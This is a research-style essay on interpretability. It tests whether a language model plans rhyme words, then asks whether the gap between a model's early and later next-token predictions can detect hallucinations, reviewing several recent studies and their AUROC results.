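The prefix and the written words completely determine the model's next prediction, so if a candidate loses influence, some word in the line must have triggered the loss. That word may have ruled the candidate out, or the model may have stopped using the candidate even though it still fitted. The comparison in step 4 is needed to distinguish these cases, because only the second is a changed plan.

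Suppression has to cover every route the information can take. Maar and colleagues suspect that steering at the line break is less effective because some information bypasses it and comes directly from the last word of the first line. If a researcher suppresses "rabbit" only at the line break, a plan that also travels by that direct route may seem to have no influence.

### The protocol applied to one rhyme

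In a hypothetical test on the carrot couplet, a readout at the line break gives "rabbit" a 0.60 probability of ending the next line. Of 200 sampled lines, 120 end in "rabbit", 60 in "habit" and 20 in something else, so the readout is accurate.

The researcher then suppresses "rabbit" at both the line break and the end of the first line. Only 20 of 200 lines now end in "rabbit", and far fewer contain a comparison such as "like a". When the unaltered model is given these lines to finish without the first line of the couplet, it also finishes them with "rabbit" less often than it does the original lines. A random change of the same size makes little difference. The researcher can therefore count "rabbit" as a plan.

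The table shows three of the lines at the position just before the last word. The gap is the KL divergence from the early prediction, with every word except "rabbit" grouped together. The last column gives the probability of "rabbit" with the first line of the couplet removed, which measures how well the remaining words suit "rabbit".

| Words written | Gap (nats) | Probability of "rabbit" | With "rabbit" suppressed | Influence | Without the first line |
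|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His hunger was like a starving | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| His hunger was a powerful | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | near 0 |
| He leapt on it like a hungry | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

After "like a starving", the plan to end the line with "rabbit" is still active. After "a powerful", that plan has no influence, but "habit" was already a likely ending at the line break, and the new words settled the choice because they don't suit a rabbit.

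The words "He leapt on it like a hungry" suit "rabbit" as well as "like a starving" does, yet the early plan has lost almost all its influence. Suppose 30 of the sampled lines, including this one, suit "rabbit" about equally well, and the plan's influence is at least 0.30 in the other 29. An influence of 0.02 in this line would then be good evidence that the model dropped its plan. The researcher could replace one word at a time to find which one caused the loss.

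The gap is only 0.33 nats on the line where the model changed its plan, but 0.86 nats on "His hunger was a powerful", where the text explains the whole gap. A threshold of 0.5 nats would therefore flag the second line and miss the first.

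## Testing whether the gap detects hallucination and other errors

Wide gaps between a model's early and later predictions would be a useful warning if they mostly came just before false statements, whether the predictions differed because the model had changed a plan or for some other reason. To test this, a researcher could read a left-to-right model's prediction for a factual token several tokens in advance, compare it with the later prediction for the same position, and check whether the gap is wider where annotators have marked a hallucination.

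No published study seems to have tested whether the gap between a model's early and later predictions detects hallucination or other errors, although the field moves quickly and one could have gone unnoticed. Researchers have tested related signals against errors, including changes between layers, uncertainty across the drafts of diffusion models, and probes that track the final answer through a chain of reasoning. None of these tests uses a left-to-right model's early prediction of a particular factual token.

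### What a fair test needs

Many hallucination tests use questions with short answers, which don't suit this comparison. When asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model may begin its answer with "William". That word is the next token after the question, so its early and later predictions are the same prediction. The test needs full-sentence answers, such as "The author of the play is William Shakespeare", so that a readout at the end of the question has to predict the name several tokens ahead.

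The test also needs labels that mark which words are wrong. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses with the hallucinated stretches marked. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used it to test simple signals such as entropy on responses from four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated stretch, but barely above 0.5 for the later tokens.

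This makes sense because once a model has written "Mia", the wrong first name in the question about the actress, "Sara" is almost certain to follow. If a hallucinated stretch has seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for each of the others, the average is only 0.56. A gap would fade in the same way if both predictions were made after the error began. The researcher should therefore read Q before the name, date or number begins, and P at its first token.

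A detector in use has no labels showing which claims are false, so the test has to score the first token of every name, date and number. Snel and Oh instead compared the first hallucinated tokens with correct tokens of every kind. Names are usually harder to predict than commas, so part of the 0.8 may come from detecting where a name, date or number starts rather than whether it is wrong. Comparing wrong names with right names, and wrong dates with right dates, would remove that advantage.

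Entropy does not reliably identify the factual tokens, either. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500 questions in complete sentences. The highest-entropy token was the start of the answer for only 20% of the questions. Annotators or a program that recognizes names and numbers would have to mark the factual tokens.

Longer responses contain more claims, so they are more likely to contain an error and also more likely to contain an unusually wide gap. If a response's score is its widest gap, length alone can make the score look predictive. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each claim separately at a fixed horizon. If only whole responses have labels, they can compare right and wrong responses of similar length.

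The researcher should choose the readout, layer, horizon and threshold on one set of questions and test them on another. Holding out individual tokens isn't enough, because tokens from the same response share a topic and often an error. Testing on a second dataset would show whether the threshold also works beyond the first.

Because of its formula, the gap can also be larger for a more confident answer, which is probably more likely to be right. If Q splits evenly between two names, KL(P‖Q) is 0.64 nats when P gives one of them 0.99, but only 0.02 nats when P gives it 0.60. A raw gap could therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 as an error detector. Subtracting the information gain doesn't help when both answers follow the same prefix, because it reduces both gaps by the same amount. The researcher has to compare claims whose later predictions are similarly confident, or add the gap to a detector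 that already uses that confidence.

### The baseline to beat

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, propose a cheap detector that needs no early prediction. It measures how concentrated the model's distribution is at the first meaningful token of a short answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:". They keep the 100 most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy H of the result:

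$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

Confidence is 1 when one token has all the probability, 0.85 when two tokens split it evenly, and 0.50 when ten do.

They tested this score on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions, with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Another model judged whether the answers were right. The table gives the average AUROC over the three models. The two agreement scores compare the model's answer with ten more samples, one word for word and the other by meaning.

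| Detector | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 |
| Word-for-word agreement | 11 | 0.834 | 0.748 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 |

First-token confidence did significantly better than agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, the difference could have been due to chance, so Gabriel and Wang claim only that first-token confidence matches the method that takes more compute. They also checked for an effect of length and found that less confident answers tended to be longer. On PopQA, this relationship nearly disappeared once they accounted for which answers were right, but on TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models.

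A perfect readout matches the shares among sampled continuations, so its gap would contain much of the same information as agreement among samples. When Gabriel and Wang added agreement in meaning to first-token confidence, the AUROC rose by only 0.021 on average. If a gap adds no more than that, training a readout to get it is hardly worthwhile. The gap has a better chance of adding more in full-sentence answers, where Gabriel and Wang did not test their score.

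To measure what the gap adds, the researcher can fit one classifier on the confidence at the start of each factual claim and another on both that confidence and the gap, then compare them on the same held-out claims. The significance tests in *The First Token Knows* imply a standard error of roughly 0.01 for the difference between two detectors on 1,000 questions, so detecting a gain below 0.02 would need a larger test. The probability of the whole answer is another baseline worth including, since it takes little compute and Gabriel and Wang did not try it.

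### What an AUROC means in use

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a detector flags half of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then raises 100 correct warnings and 160 false ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.72, not far below the best TriviaQA result above.

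The next table shows the same detector applied to models with different error rates. The last row has the average error rate of Gabriel and Wang's three models on PopQA.

| Errors in 1,000 answers | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 190 | 12% |
| 200 | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| 760 | 380 | 48 | 89% |

A detector can therefore look much more useful when tested on questions that a model usually gets wrong than it would be in a product with few errors. A stricter threshold reduces false warnings but misses many more errors. With 200 errors and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detector would flag 8 right answers and catch only 14 of the errors.

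Whether 160 false warnings are acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged answers. If it looks up each one in a trusted source, 260 searches find 100 errors, about twice as many as checking 260 answers at random would find. If it withholds them, users lose 160 correct answers. A study of the gap should therefore report the share of errors caught and the share of warnings that are correct at a stated threshold, using a realistic error rate.

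### Instability from one token to the next

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested a signal that looks similar to the gap. They measured how much a model's next-token distribution changes from one step to the next. The score for each step adds the Jensen-Shannon divergence between consecutive distributions to the entropy of the current one:

$$I_t = \text{JSD}(P_t, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t)$$

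A response's instability is the highest value within it. Across six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, instability predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.71 on the maths problems of GSM8K and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA. When the analysis used only the first 50 tokens of each response, to control for length, the range on GSM8K fell to between 0.57 and 0.65.

Consecutive distributions are predictions for different positions. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model predicts "New", and one token later it predicts "York". The two distributions barely overlap, even though the model has been consistent. A large change between steps is normal in fluent text, so it should be weak evidence of an error.

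For Llama-3.2-1B on 300 GSM8K problems, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.650 for entropy alone and 0.511 for divergence alone, which is close to guessing. In the first 50 tokens, divergence alone fell to 0.418. The model solved only about 37 of the problems, so all these figures are uncertain, but there is little sign that divergence adds anything to entropy. Chen and colleagues suggest that divergence may have varied too little to be useful because they recorded only the top 50 tokens at each step, and consecutive lists can have few tokens in common.

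The timing of the instability may be more informative. In 100 responses from the same model, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the response and 14% (2 of 14) when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that early instability leaves the model time to recover, but the sample of late peaks is small.

On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the relationship reversed, with correct answers tending to be less stable than wrong ones (AUROC 0.05). Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers that were stable but wrong. However, the model's accuracy was under 3%, far below chance, so the answer format may have caused many of the apparent errors. They describe the score as a diagnostic for unstable reasoning and say it is not a hallucination detector.

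### Right answers that the model had available

A gap might reveal an error if the model first favoured the right answer and then chose another. Yeom and colleagues tested part of this by measuring how often the right answer is still a strong candidate when a model gives a wrong one. At the first token of a short answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted version of the right answer.

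In one case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its possible first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had probabilities of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.13, for a total of 0.49. Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, because its probability of 0.31 was higher than that of any single token for the cathedral.

Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) on questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Commitment failures made up 16% of the errors in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B.

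Large models may know the answer to fewer of the questions they get wrong than the almost half that those figures suggest. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote a token that could begin the right answer and then continued with something else, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" may have come from Levine rather than Smith. The model passed over the right answer at the first token in only 3% to 10% of all errors. Some of these may even be scoring mistakes. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it contained one of the accepted names, so a right answer in other words could look like a commitment failure.

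Larger instruction-tuned models also gave their wrong choices higher probabilities. When Qwen models chose a wrong first token over the right one, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest. In versions without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30. Such errors would probably become harder to catch using first-token confidence as models grow.

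It is unclear whether a gap would catch these errors. Yeom and colleagues measured the probabilities at only one moment, and their measure requires knowing the right answer, so it can't serve as a detector. The error would produce a gap only if the balance between the cathedral and "Mos" had shifted as the model wrote, and an early readout might already have given them the same probabilities as the later one.

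### When right and wrong responses separate

Some errors may begin with the first token. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. In 23 of the 25 cases analysed, the predictions of the correct and hallucinated runs diverged as soon as the model had written one token.

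Before that token, the predictions were identical because the runs had the same prompt. An early prediction read from the prompt therefore can't be used to tell which runs will go wrong. Any difference between the runs' gaps must come from the tokens the model has sampled since, and a run that starts with an unlikely token may have a wide gap whether it ends up right or wrong.

Akarlar also copied hidden states between runs. Copying a state from a hallucinated run into a correct one made the correct run go wrong in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer. Copying in the other direction repaired only 33.3% of hallucinated runs at its best layer. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy for models to fall into and hard to escape. But each figure comes from only 24 trials on eight prompts and is the highest of 28 layers. New samples without copying were right only 10.4% of the time,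 so the model may often have gone wrong whatever state it received. The control experiments tested repairs and did not check this. The results are at most suggestive, since the study used one small model and so few prompts.

### Errors that the rest of the text agrees with

Any consistency measure will struggle with a false statement that the model goes on to support. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *DeepLook*, with a system that looks ahead when the model's confidence drops compared with the preceding text. Their largest version samples 64 possible continuations and extends each by another 512 tokens. It normally continues with the one where the model is most confident over those extra tokens. It also completes some of the other high-scoring continuations and takes a vote on the final answer.

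On competition maths, DeepLook was about as accurate as DeepConf, another method guided by the model's confidence, while generating 87% fewer tokens. Wrong solutions by Qwen3-32B contained about twice as many uncertain stretches as right ones (11.6 against 5.7), although these counts are not adjusted for solution length.

DeepLook did less well on GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 64.6% of the questions correctly with DeepLook and 71.7% with DeepConf, and for Qwen3-32B the figures were 72.7% and 73.0%. Yang and colleagues illustrate the reason with a case where the model invents a fact and then reasons from it consistently. The continuation gets a high score because the model is confident about what follows from the invented fact.

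The accuracy figures don't prove that this explains the loss. DeepConf also relies on the model's own confidence, and it generated far more tokens on these questions. The drop for DeepSeek-R1-8B is only 14 of the 198 questions. But the invented fact is a clear example of an error that looking ahead can't expose, since the later text is what one would expect if the fact were true.

False statements also tend to occur together. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context*, examined GPT-3 responses with each sentence labeled for accuracy and found that hallucinations were more likely after a hallucinated sentence than after a correct one. Earlier mistakes may lead to later ones, or the model may have little information about a subject and get several unrelated facts wrong.

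Lee and colleagues used this pattern to improve detection. A second model writes four candidate next sentences, then judges whether the original sentence is accurate given each one. They added this step to two existing detection methods and to their own simple baseline, which asks a model whether the sentence is accurate. They tested each method with three judging models. Averaged over six datasets, the AUROC rose in all nine combinations, by 0.6 to 5.9 points.

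These gains show that future text can help detect hallucination, but the method depends on a model judging the text's claims. The sampled sentences help partly because they often contain further false statements, which may be easier to recognize than the first. The gap, by contrast, measures only whether an early and a later prediction agree. Once the false sentence is in the context, both predictions can be based on it and agree on the next false statement.

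### Which errors a gap could catch

A hypothetical model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers in a full sentence. The early prediction of the name, Q, is taken at the end of the question, and the later one, P, just before the name. Any probability not on Canberra, the right answer, is on Sydney.

| Case | Canberra in Q | Canberra in P | Model writes | Gap (nats) | Entropy of P (nats) |
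|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm false belief | 0.05 | 0.05 | Sydney | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lasting doubt | 0.50 | 0.50 | Sydney | 0 | 0.69 |
| Slip | 0.80 | 0.10 | Sydney | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Correction | 0.20 | 0.90 | Canberra | 1.15 | 0.33 |

Neither the gap nor a confidence score detects an error when the model confidently predicts the same false answer early and late. Only checking an outside source can reveal it. When the model is uncertain in both predictions, entropy is high, so a confidence score would detect the error but the gap would not.

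Slips are the errors that a gap could help detect. For example, a model asked for Australia's capital might at first favour Canberra, then begin its sentence with "The largest city and capital is", which leads it to Sydney. By then it predicts Sydney fairly confidently, so a confidence score might not flag the error. Copying a number wrongly from a document could be the same kind of error, if the model's early prediction was the right number.

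The correction has the same gap and entropy as the slip, so a detector that uses only these two numbers can't tell them apart. The share of wide gaps that mark an error depends on how common slips are relative to corrections. If slips were three times as common, the share would be 75%. No one seems to have counted either for factual claims in left-to-right models. In the diffusion model that Wang and colleagues tested on short arithmetic problems, revision changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If factual answers in left-to-right models changed in similar proportions, most wide gaps would mark a correction.
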